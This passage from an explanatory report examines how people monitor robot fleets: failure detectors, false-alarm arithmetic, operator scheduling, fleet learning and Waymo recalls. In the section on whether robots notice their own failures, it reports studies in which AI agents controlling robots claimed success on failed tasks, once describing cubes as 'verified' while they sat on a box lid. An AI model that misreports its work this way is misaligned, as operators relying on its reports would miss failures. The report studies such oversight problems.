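That test was very small, but simulations also show why the combination helps. When robots mostly failed by sticking to a bad plan, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Adding the video judge raised this to 93%, while false alarms rose by seven percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. When it had only a single image instead of video, it raised an alarm on every run, successful or not. Current models may well do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

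STAC is also slow, because it has to generate so many plans. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 plans, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for FAIL-Detect. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this delay by comparing only the plans the robot has already made, and adds a check for unfamiliar activity inside the network.

FAIL-Detect had a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures that a monitor catches and the share of successes that it leaves alone, so random guessing scores 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best version of the method for each test. *SAFE* reports a different measure, which is how often a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. This happened about 78% of the time on simulated tasks that the monitor hadn't encountered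 before. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step.

All of these monitors are much better than guessing, but none is close to perfect, and they get worse in new conditions. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey towels was given a green one. In another, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula lying beside it. When the alarm thresholds were based on ordinary conditions, most methods performed worse, and some raised alarms on nearly every successful run. Setting a separate threshold for each situation helped, but engineers need successful runs from every situation in advance to do this.

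In Agia's tests, some signs of trouble led to many more false alarms than others. Simulated robots that had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that looked for unfamiliar images raised false alarms in all of those successful runs, while the three versions of STAC did so in 3% to 15% of them.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare a monitor like *SAFE* for change by adding runs with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions, both when training it and when setting its threshold. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are real. With the added runs, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on one real-robot policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 on another. The monitor was still of little use on the second policy, where more than half the runs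 failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, VLA-TuG, with two changes from older methods. It learns from the part of a failed run before anything has visibly gone wrong, so it can warn early. Its calibration also sets limits on both false alarms and missed failures. If no threshold can meet both limits, the method gives none, which happened in four to seven of 14 tests, depending on the limits. Where it did give a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of tests, compared with at most 21% for older methods.

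Early warning is still hard. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG caught about 26% of failures by the time they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%. The best version of *SAFE* caught 25%. A packing arm can often recover after a late warning by pausing while someone fixes the problem, but the warning is much less useful if the robot has already dropped a glass.

### Do robots notice their own failures?

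A robot that could recognise and fix its own mistakes would trigger fewer alerts. General AI agents, which run on models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, have made this a realistic possibility. These agents look at camera images, reason in words and send commands to the robot.

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 40 simulated tasks, each with at least one hidden trap. For example, a lock opens only if the key turns the unusual way, or the robot can grip a thin card only after sliding it over the edge of a board. Repeating the obvious approach never works. Agents got no feedback until they ran out of time or declared that they had finished. They could then try again, up to three attempts in all.

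| Agent | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |

The best agents correct many of their own errors. In 87% of GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt successes, something went wrong and the agent fixed it. Each fix could save an operator a call. The figures for three attempts need more careful interpretation, because the agent learned from the evaluator that it had failed, and in most tasks the software then put everything back in place. In a home or a warehouse, a person would probably have to tell the agent it had failed and put things back.

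The leading agents struggled mainly to work out what had gone wrong. When Xie and colleagues told them the hidden cause, recovery after a failed attempt rose from 43% to 93% for Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for Astra. This is encouraging for remote assistance, because an operator who understands the problem may only have to explain it rather than take over the arm.

But the operator has to hear about the problem. In two tasks where the failure was hard to see, the agents claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. If a company had relied on those claims, its operators would have heard about at most 15% of the failures. In one case, Opus 5.5 had to put two cubes in a box with a transparent lid. The gripper repeatedly stopped on its way down, and the agent concluded that the cube had reached the bottom. It later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified", but both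 were on the lid.

In 69% of such false claims by Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent noted something odd in its written reasoning and then explained it as normal. Telling Opus 5.5 to check every goal raised its success on these failures only from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. More detailed instructions did better. When GPT-6.1-Sol was told to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements and to recheck earlier steps, its rate of false claims across all the tasks fell from 22% to 14%.

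Xie and colleagues designed these tasks to catch agents out, so false claims may be less common in ordinary work. But in *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that AI agents controlling robots wrongly claimed success on 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted.

### 218 alerts an hour

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each do 20 tasks an hour, and one task in 1,000 fails. Suppose also that its monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of successful tasks, which is better than the results of any detector above on unfamiliar tasks.

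The fleet does 20,000 tasks an hour, of which 20 fail. The monitor catches 18 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 19,980 tasks, or about 200. Operators therefore get about 218 alerts an hour, most of them false. If each takes a minute to check, that is 218 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep more than three and a half people busy without a break. Some studies suggest that operators should be busy no more than 70% of the time, in which case the company would need more than five.

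This is still far better than the 143 or more people it would take to watch the robots directly. But about 11 in every 12 alerts are false, and people who get that many false alarms may stop checking them carefully.

Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which comes from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail, *d* the share of failures that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

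share of alerts that are real = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Fleet of 1,000 robots | Real alerts an hour | False alerts an hour | Share real | Operators kept fully busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 200 | 8% | 3.6 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 18 | 20 | 47% | 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate of 5% | 18 | 999 | 2% | 17 |
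| 1.7% of tasks fail | 306 | 197 | 61% | 8.4 |

When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate largely determines how many people the company needs. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would remove 180 alerts an hour, while catching every failure instead of 90% would add two. The 5% limit Agia aimed for would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms an hour in this fleet, though it sounds strict in a laboratory.

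The last row uses the failure rate of the 96-robot fleet's model in the final phone-packing tests. When robots fail that often, most alerts are real, and the operators' main problem is the failures. As the robots improve, a growing share of the alerts will be false unless the monitor improves too.

A monitor can therefore look much better in laboratory tests than it would in service. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of VLA-TuG's alerts would be real, but failures were common in their tests, and they allowed false alarms on 10% to 50% of successful runs. If one task in 1,000 failed and the monitor raised false alarms on 10% of successful tasks, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real, even if it caught every failure.

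A change in conditions could also overwhelm the operators. If a supplier changes the colour of the phone boxes, every copy of the monitor may start flagging ordinary work as unfamiliar, even if the robots are all packing correctly. If the false-alarm rate jumped from 1% to 50%, the fleet would produce about 10,000 alerts an hour, enough work for 167 people.

### Checking the alerts before a person sees them

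A company can put a second, more careful monitor between the first one and the operators. Suppose the second monitor dismisses 90% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones. The operators would then get about 20 false alerts and 16 real ones an hour, which is less than one person's work. However, the two monitors together would catch 81% of failures, while the first alone would catch 90%.

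*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for a laboratory robot that moves liquids between small wells. A webcam films the tip that holds the liquid, and a simple statistical model compares the images with normal runs. In recorded tests, this model alone caught 23 of 36 deliberate failures but flagged six of ten normal wells. In live use, the model therefore can't stop the robot. It passes anything unusual to Claude Opus 4.7, which decides whether to pause.

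Sending only the unusual wells to Claude would cost an estimated $1.63 for a plate of 96 wells, compared with $10.33 for checking them all. But the second stage can't catch a failure that the first stage lets through. When the robot left some red dye in the tip, the two-stage system caught it in three of five trials, while Claude caught it in all five when it checked every well. When the tip was empty, the two-stage system caught three of five failures and checking every well caught two, because a tip that was never filled looks like one that has been emptied properly.

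Such a monitor is easy to copy. Setty and colleagues ran their system on up to 16 simulated robots, and it judged 15 of 16 test procedures correctly regardless of how many copies were running. Sixteen copies finished the work almost eight times as fast as one. At 26.5 megabytes, VLA-TuG is small enough for a company to install on every robot.

The people who read the alerts don't multiply in the same way. If the fleet in the example doubles to 2,000 robots, it will produce 436 alerts an hour and keep more than seven people busy. A monitor lets each person cover many more robots, but the number of people still has to grow with the fleet unless each robot sends fewer alerts.

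### When is a monitor independent?

Two monitors can miss the same failures, just as two copies of a model can make the same mistake. A monitor can also share a weakness with the robot it checks.

| Monitor | What it shares with the robot | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Weights and cameras | One involving an object that the network hasn't detected |
| STAC | Weights and cameras | A steady plan to do the wrong thing |
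| FAIL-Detect | Cameras and examples of successful work | A mistake in a familiar-looking scene |
| Video judge using the robot's cameras | Cameras | Anything hidden from those cameras |
| The agent's own report | Everything | Any mistake the agent believes is a success |

A monitor can be useful even if it shares weights with the policy it watches. *SAFE* works because a policy's network can contain signs of failure even while the policy carries on. Reading those signs is fast and takes little compute, and an outside camera has no access to them. But if the network doesn't detect a transparent lid, its internal activity can't reveal that the cubes are on top of the lid.

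A monitor that reads the network also depends on the version of the model. After an update, the same numbers may mean something different, so engineers should retrain the monitor and set a new threshold. Training takes VLA-TuG only 6.8 seconds, but it needs recordings of the new version succeeding and failing. Podolinsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini model mark when and how each failed run went wrong. This cost about one cent per run, but the monitor may learn Gemini's mistakes.

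Asking the same model again helps less than one might expect. Setty and colleagues called the model several times and took a majority vote, but the answers tended to contain the same errors, and the majority sometimes outvoted a correct answer. They got better results by asking for three assessments from different points of view in a single call and pausing if any of them found a failure.

Setty and colleagues' system is more independent than most, because it has its own camera and its models play no part in controlling the robot. But when the robot left water in the tip instead of dye, the two-stage system missed the failure in all five trials, and Claude caught it only once when it checked every well. Clear water in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. Setty and colleagues suggest adding a camera above the plate to measure how much liquid has arrived.

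For many jobs, a good independent check may not involve AI. A scale under the packing table could detect a missing charger by its weight, even if the robot, its monitor and a video judge all wrongly classified the box as complete. It wouldn't detect a scratched phone, so the company would still need other checks.

The hardest number to measure is how many failures a monitor misses. In the example fleet, nearly 19,800 tasks an hour produce no alert, and two of them are failures. An operator who inspected these tasks at random would have to check about 10,000, on average, to find one failure. Planting faults and counting how many the monitor catches, as Setty and colleagues did, is much quicker, but it tests the monitor only on the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

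## How should a few operators divide their attention among many robots?

A fleet that produces 218 alerts an hour needs several operators. The company has to decide which operator takes each alert, and which robots to help first when too few operators are free.

### Own robots or a shared pool

A company can give each operator a fixed group of robots, or let any free operator take the next robot's request for help. With fixed groups, operators can remember what each robot was doing, and it is clear who is responsible for a robot that goes wrong without asking for help. But one operator may have three robots waiting while a colleague has nothing to do.

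Pooling removes that imbalance. In the earlier example of 1,000 robots and 20 operators, it cut the average wait from a minute to a fraction of a second. However, a pooled operator often knows nothing about the robot beforehand, so each problem may take longer to understand. Suppose this lengthens the average interaction from 60 seconds to 90. By the same queue formula, a robot waits about three seconds and is working again after about 93 seconds, rather than two minutes in the fixed groups. But the operators are busy 75% of the time instead of 50%, and if interactions took two minutes, 20 operators couldn't keep up.

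Pooling therefore suits short questions that an operator can answer from a few seconds of video, as most robotaxi questions are. Fixed groups make more sense when the operator needs to know a robot's history or has to spot problems that the robot doesn't report. A company could also send each request to whoever last helped that robot, and to someone else only if that person is busy.

### Two people, one set of robots

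In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search a simulated site for explosives, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six robots that looked for bombs inside buildings, and others also had eight mine-sweeping robots. Either member of a pair could command any robot, and a robot that received conflicting orders followed the latest one. The experiment had no pairs in which each person controlled a fixed group of robots, so it can't show whether that is better than sharing them all.

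Adding a second person raised the average number of mines found in 20 minutes only from 28 to 30.5. Whetten and colleagues think the task itself limited the gain, because most of the mines lay near the doors of buildings, and once people had cleared those, the rest were harder to find. The task may also have limited the gain in bombs found, since there were only five buildings to search.

Adding a second operator made the work easier. With both kinds of robot, members of pairs reported 27% less time pressure than people working alone, and each answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. Each also kept at least 35% fewer robots in use.

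Pairs found more mines when one partner ran most of the mine-sweepers. The correlation was 0.89, though it comes from only about eight pairs, who chose their own roles. There was no such correlation for bombs.

#### The case for spare time

The experiment left open whether operators with spare time get more out of their robots, so Whetten and colleagues used a simulation. In it, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator attends to it and falls steadily during neglect. The operator can keep at most ten robots above a minimum level of performance. With fewer robots, the operator can return to each one before its performance has fallen to the minimum and raise it higher than before. Total performance was highest with five robots, half the operator's capacity.

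This result depends heavily on the assumptions. With the values in the simulation, a robot whose operator has no spare time never rises above a tenth of its maximum performance, so extra attention helps enormously. A packing arm that works at full speed until it gets stuck would gain little from an early visit. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare time depends on their model, which also leaves out errors and any loss from switching between robots.

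They also found that two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% penalty for the time spent communicating, but this takes twice the staff. The stronger reason to keep spare capacity is that requests arrive unevenly and queues grow quickly when everyone is busy.

### Which robot goes first?

Suppose three warehouse robots stop within seconds of one another, and only one operator is free. Robot A, which stopped first, has a strap tangled in its wheels and needs six minutes of help. Robot B can't read a label and needs one minute. Robot C is leaning against a loaded shelf and needs three minutes.

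| Order | A waits | B waits | C waits | Total wait | Cost if a minute of C's waiting counts as ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (A, B, C) | 0 min | 6 min | 7 min | 13 min | 76 |
| Shortest job first (B, C, A) | 4 min | 0 min | 1 min | 5 min | 14 |
| Highest risk first (C, B, A) | 4 min | 3 min | 0 min | 7 min | 7 |

The operator works for ten minutes either way, but changing the order cuts the total wait from 13 minutes to five. Taking the shortest job first always gives the lowest total when all the robots are already waiting. If the shelf might fall, though, C should go first, because a minute of waiting matters far more for C than for the others.

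The software can account for both risk and length by dividing the loss from each minute a robot waits by the length of its job, then starting with the highest result. A slightly riskier robot should therefore wait if the other job is much shorter. C takes three times as long as B, so it should go first only if each minute it waits causes more than three times as much loss.

Unlike first come, first served, these rules require the software to predict how long a job will take and how dangerous the delay is before a person has looked at the robot. Under either rule, new requests can also keep moving ahead of A, so a practical system would raise a robot's priority the longer it waits.

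### All the alarms or one at a time?

If software can work out a good order, it could show operators only the next robot. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether this was best in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. In each of two experiments, 30 people used simulated robots to search an office building for victims. Their main job was to spot victims on the robots' cameras and mark them on a map, and they also had to free robots that got into trouble.

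The first experiment used six robots and failures of equal difficulty, so the order of repairs shouldn't have mattered. People who saw a list of all the alarms took a total of 933 seconds to attend to robots in trouble, compared with 1,120 for those who saw one alarm at a time and 1,210 for those with no alarms. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. People with the full list were also quicker to attend to a robot when a victim came into view. All three groups found about the same number of victims.

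The second experiment used eight robots and four kinds of failure, including a frozen camera and a delay in the controls. The researchers had timed repairs beforehand, so the software could present the shortest job first. In theory, that order should have produced the best results.

| Average per session | All alarms | One at a time, shortest first | One at a time, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
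| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but never marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False victim marks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Shortest-first did better than order of arrival on repairs, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and it didn't beat letting people choose for themselves. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people switch tasks less efficiently when they don't choose the next one. A single alarm also gives no information about the other robots, so the operator has to work out the situation again after every switch. People may also have ignored the software when it conflicted with their own plans.

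People who used the full list overlooked the most victims and reported more frustration, perhaps because they spent more attention on choosing and repairing robots. Letting people choose from the list did slightly better where repairs are the main work, but a queue may help an operator who must also watch for something else.

Neither experiment closely resembles a robotaxi support centre. A support agent who answers one car's question and moves on has no wider search to keep in mind, so being unable to choose which car to help may matter less.

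### Suggesting instead of dictating

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, tested a compromise in which software recommends which robot to attend to, but the operator decides. They used Crandall and Cummings's eight-minute maze task and scored people on the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

People needed the help. In an earlier study with 16 participants, many of those with eight robots sent too many into the maze and couldn't get them all out. Participants could have left some robots outside, but only three did.

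Crandall and colleagues modeled how the robots and operators behaved, then used the model to search for the best ranking of priorities in each minute of the task. Each minute had 24 possible rankings, which made about 110 billion combinations over eight minutes. The model predicted that the best combination they found would raise the average score by nearly three points.

Twelve new people then supervised eight robots in three ways. They chose robots themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button and took the robot the software selected. The average score was lowest with the button, but the scores didn't differ significantly. With the button, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction than when they chose for themselves, apparently because they had to work out why they were looking at that robot. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer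 interaction times into their model, its predictions matched the results.

Even a small change could make the model's predictions wrong. After a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, one visual search task took 15 seconds instead of 20, and the researchers had to correct the original predictions to account for this.

Eight of the 12 people liked the highlighted recommendations best, and eight liked the button least, although the button lowered their reported workload. With highlighting, their choices matched the recommendations only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% when the recommendations were hidden. Some said the highlights drew their attention to robots they would have missed.

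Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide attention rather than dictate it. The advice is reasonable, but their evidence for it mainly concerns acceptance and safety when the model is wrong. The study had 12 participants, too few to detect a modest difference in performance.

*Attune* (2026) describes a tool that records where an operator looks while watching several robots, then asks what drew their eye. Gaze patterns differed between people, so a highlight that helps guide one operator's attention might not help another.

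### Teaching the robots while helping them

In all of these experiments, the robot learns nothing from the help it gets. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, describe interactive fleet learning, in which each correction also becomes training data for a policy that every robot shares. It works as a loop:

1. Software gives every robot a priority score.
2. Each free person takes over the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping, and stays for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
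3. The software records what the person does and retrains the shared policy on all the corrections so far.
4. Every robot uses the updated policy, and the ranking starts again.

The method that Hoque and colleagues recommend ranks stuck robots first, since they can do nothing until someone resets them. It ranks robots that are uncertain what to do second, measuring uncertainty by how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree. Robots that seem likely to get stuck are last. At the start of training, however, stuck robots get no help, because people's time is more useful for teaching a poor policy than for resetting robots that will soon get stuck again. Leaving a robot stuck might be acceptable in a laboratory, but not if the robot is a car stopped in traffic.

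#### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues measure success by return on human effort:

return on human effort = (people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total time people spend helping)

Here the reward is one point for each completed task, and the extra 1 avoids dividing by zero if nobody helps. Suppose ten people and 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks with 199 hours of help. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / (199 + 1), or 1. If the robots later complete the same number of tasks with 99 hours of help, the return doubles to 2.

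The measure counts only the time people spend helping, not the time they spend waiting for a surge, though the company pays them for both. It also excludes how long robots wait, except where waiting reduces the number of completed tasks. A company that staffed its fleet to maximise this number could keep too few operators in reserve.

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the recommended ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. On the walking tasks, ten supervisors gave the highest return, and 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25 did. With only one supervisor, robots got stuck faster than that person could reset them.

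However, the supervisors were trained computer programs, not people. They understood every robot's situation perfectly and could switch between robots instantly, so they lacked two of the main limitations that cause people to manage fewer robots than the basic formula predicts.

In the physical test, two people helped four robot arms push a cube to a target, and the recommended ranking performed best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good moves. A policy trained on those choices will look uncertain even where it doesn't need help.

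The robots that most need help aren't always the best ones to learn from. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran the policies in simulation without further corrections. On the cube task, the policy trained by helping robots at random completed 7,360 attempts, while the one trained using the recommended ranking completed 6,033. On two-legged walking, the recommended ranking led by only 771 to 746.

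#### Newer systems need fewer corrections

In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a monitor that predicts trouble and calls a person, who watches and takes over if necessary. Over three rounds of training, the robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on real robot arms. With help, the success rate stayed above 95%. The return on human effort also rose, partly because the monitor becomes less sensitive on tasks where people intervene less often.

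That adjustment assumes that operators intervene less because the robots have improved. Operators could also intervene less because they are tired or have stopped checking carefully. The monitor would then call them less often when they were missing failures.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rely less on corrections in *Learning while Deploying*. They trained one policy for eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and brewing tea, on 16 two-armed robots. The policy learned from the robots' successes and failures as well as from occasional human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95%.

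*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 96-robot study, went further and stopped using corrections after the initial training. Its final policies succeeded 12.3 and 11.5 percentage points more often, on average, than two methods that kept using them. The methods differed in more than their use of corrections, since one of the two trained on a single robot and the other updated its policy only once. If the trend continues, operators will spend less time demonstrating movements and more time judging results and putting things back in place.

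### Generalists and specialists

Physical work limits pooling, because a remote operator can't pick up a dropped cup. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work for 12 robots between two people. A floor operator watches the robots, resets their surroundings and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs rescuing. A teleoperator in another location, wearing a virtual-reality headset, then receives that robot's camera feed and takes control. Good remote control can take weeks or months to learn, so it makes sense to have someone else do the resetting.

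Across four tasks, the system reached success rates of 80% to 95% and completed work 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as the original model. Software that removes unhelpful parts of recordings before training also contributed to these gains, so they don't show how much the division of roles helped. The floor operator's key presses also train a model to predict when a robot needs rescuing. That model could eventually take over some of the watching.

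Giving operators specialised roles loses some of the benefit of pooling them. If two robots need remote control at once, one must wait for the only teleoperator, even if the floor operator is free. *Reverse to Advance* suggests staggering the robots' working and training periods so that fewer call for help together, but the study didn't test this with several robots. Staggering also can't prevent calls triggered by a power cut or a faulty update.

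Larger fleets can arrange operators in tiers. Generalists answer routine questions and pass difficult cases to specialists, as Waymo does with its collision team. The design by Qin and colleagues adds lower tiers, in which robots and fleet software try to solve a problem before it reaches an operator.

Emergency specialists need a lot of spare time. Suppose a fleet has one emergency an hour on average, and each takes 20 minutes to handle. A single specialist would be busy when a third of the emergencies began. With two specialists, both would be busy only about 5% of the time, but each would be idle for 83% of a shift.

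The company could have emergency specialists answer routine calls between emergencies. But if an emergency interrupts a call, someone else has to take over a half-solved problem. Specialists also need regular practice if emergencies are rare.

### One answer for many robots

When many robots have the same problem, an operator may not need to answer each one separately. Lewis and colleagues noticed a mild form of this benefit in serving the shortest jobs first, which tends to put similar failures together and lets people reuse the same approach. Software could go further by grouping identical requests and sending one answer to all the robots that made them.

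Suppose that during a blackout, 200 cars at 40 junctions send requests to check whether the traffic lights are out. Each request takes an agent 30 seconds to answer, and 20 agents are on duty. Answering every car separately takes five minutes. Answering once per junction takes one minute, and answering once for the whole area takes 30 seconds. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which similarly gives many cars the same information at once.

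An operator can give one answer for several robots only when the question is about a fact they share. During a power cut, "Are the traffic lights out?" may have the same answer for every car at a junction, but "Is it safe to go now?" depends on what is crossing in front of each car. Even a shared answer can become out of date when the power returns.

Grouping also changes what a mistake does. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong:

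| | Average number of cars misled | Chance that no car is misled | Chance that all 200 are misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate answers | 2 | 13% | Practically zero |
| One answer for all 200 | 2 | 99% | 1% |

On average, the same number of cars get a wrong answer whether operators answer them separately or as a group. With separate answers, usually only one or two cars are misled, while a grouped answer occasionally misleads the whole group. Two misled cars may cause a delay or a minor crash. If 200 cars act on the same wrong answer within a minute, no support centre could correct them one at a time.

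Grouping also saves enough time for a second agent to answer. Suppose two agents answer separately and the software acts only when they agree. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. But people who look at the same unclear video tend to make the same mistake. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, both are wrong about 0.3% of the time. That is still a large improvement over one agent, and showing the second agent video from a different car could reduce the correlation.

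A grouped answer that dismisses alerts can do subtler harm by hiding real failures. In the earlier example, a change in the colour of phone boxes produced about 10,000 false alerts an hour. One operator could clear them all by telling the system that the new boxes are fine. But real failures also trigger about 18 alerts an hour, and a blanket dismissal would hide those too. A safer answer would accept the new colour but leave the monitor's other checks in place.

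If the fleet learns from its operators, a wrong answer can also enter the training data and outlast the surge.

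## Can people oversee and stop the shared model instead of each robot?

The main argument for overseeing the shared model itself is that a correction in the training data can affect every robot in a fleet, just as a wrong answer can. One update can fix a fault in a thousand cars that share a model, whereas a thousand human drivers with the same bad habit would each need a lesson. Engineers can also test the model before any robot runs it, and whatever happens to one robot is evidence about all the others.

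The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reasoned this way in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week with the same driving system, so NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before and opened an investigation into the system. The same mistake by a human driver would have been little evidence about other drivers.

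### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 robot-hours on average. One robot working day and night would take about 417 days to show it, and its owner might blame bad luck. A fleet of 1,000 robots would show it in about ten hours.

The fault also does harm faster in a large fleet. If people need 24 hours to respond, the fleet works another 24,000 robot-hours, and about 2.4 more cases follow. A staged release reduces this number by giving the new software to a few robots first. If 50 robots have it, about 0.12 more cases follow in the same 24 hours.

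But 50 robots take 200 hours on average to produce the first case. If the company ends the trial after a week, there is a 43% chance that the fault won't have appeared, in which case every robot gets the faulty version.

| Release plan | Chance that the trial reveals the fault | Average number of cases, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 robots at once | No trial | 3.4 |
| 50 robots for a week, then the rest | 57% | 2.1 |
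| 50 robots for 25 days, then the rest | 95% | 1.2 |

Staged release helps much more with common faults. If a fault occurs once in 100 robot-hours, the full fleet has 240 further cases within a day, compared with 12 in a group of 50 robots. The fault would also appear in the smaller group within about two hours.

A rare software fault can go unnoticed until after release, as one did at Waymo. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the cars already had features for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

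The filing doesn't give the number of cars that had the release before mid-September. But the 3,067 affected cars received 12 citations for this behaviour in about 50 days, or one for every 13,000 days of driving by a single car. At that rate, 150 cars trying the release for 25 days would have received 0.3 citations on average. Citations miss some cases, but a trial of that size that found no problems would still have been weak evidence that the release was safe.

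### Testing, comparing and sampling

Before a release, engineers can run the model in simulation and on test robots. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a fault is rarer than once in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours without a failure. Many computers running simulations in parallel can complete those hours quickly, but the result applies only to the simulated conditions.

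During a staged release, the company can compare robots that run the new version with robots that still run the old one. It should choose the first group at random, since robots in an easier district would make any release look good. Suppose each robot needs help about once every ten hours, as Waymo's cars seem to in California. In a ten-hour day, 50 robots would need help about 50 times, give or take seven. A new version that doubled this number would stand out on the first day, but a 10% rise would take about eight days to detect. Frequent events like these can give an early warning, but their rate may not change when a release introduces a rare and dangerous fault.

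After the release, people can review a sample of runs. If they choose runs at random, they will spend nearly all their time on ordinary successes. Reviewing every run that involves a particular situation is more efficient. In October 2025, Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school-bus fault while analysing a rise in how often cars passed a bus with its stop arm out. But this method can miss relevant runs, because a car that doesn't recognise a school bus won't flag the encounter for review.

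After finding a failure, people still have to correct the model, and a neural network has no faulty line of code to rewrite. Agia presents a method called CUPID for tracing a policy's failures to the human demonstrations that contributed to them. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Engineers can then remove the demonstrations that made failure more likely and retrain the policy.

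### When a thousand runs count as twenty

If robots tend to fail together, a large number of runs is weaker evidence than it looks. For estimating a failure rate, *n* runs with a correlation of *r* between them are worth only this many independent runs:

effective number of runs = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With the illustrative correlation of *r* = 0.05 used earlier, 1,000 simultaneous runs give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and 50 give about as much as 14. Adding robots cannot raise the equivalent number of independent runs above 1/*r*, which is 20 here. A company learns more by running the same robots in different places, in different weather and on different jobs.

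Waymo's trouble on freeways was clustered in this way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Five of the six happened on 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. So 12 of these 13 cases happened on two days. In early April, an engineer reviewing data from the fleet's thousands of cars would have seen little sign of the problem.

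Tests and samples both miss some rare situations, because engineers can test only the situations they think of and a sample can contain only what has already happened. For example, a thousand cars that drive through a dry month provide almost no evidence about how they would handle a flood.

### How quickly Waymo has corrected its fleet

Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 give a rough idea of how fast a company can correct a whole fleet. Waymo owns the cars and can change their software remotely, so a recall doesn't require taking them to a workshop.

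| Fault | Cars recalled | First fleet-wide response | Software fix | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | A decision to issue a fix, 38 days after the first known case | On every car after 56 days | More violations and a federal inquiry |
| Driving into floods on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, the same day | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall | Several cars stuck in Bay Area floods in November |
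| Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway limits in April, and again the day after the Bay Area cases | On every car 42 days after the Bay Area cases | 11 closed-lane cases in October and November |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Withdrawal from all freeways | Not ready in late November | Too early to tell |
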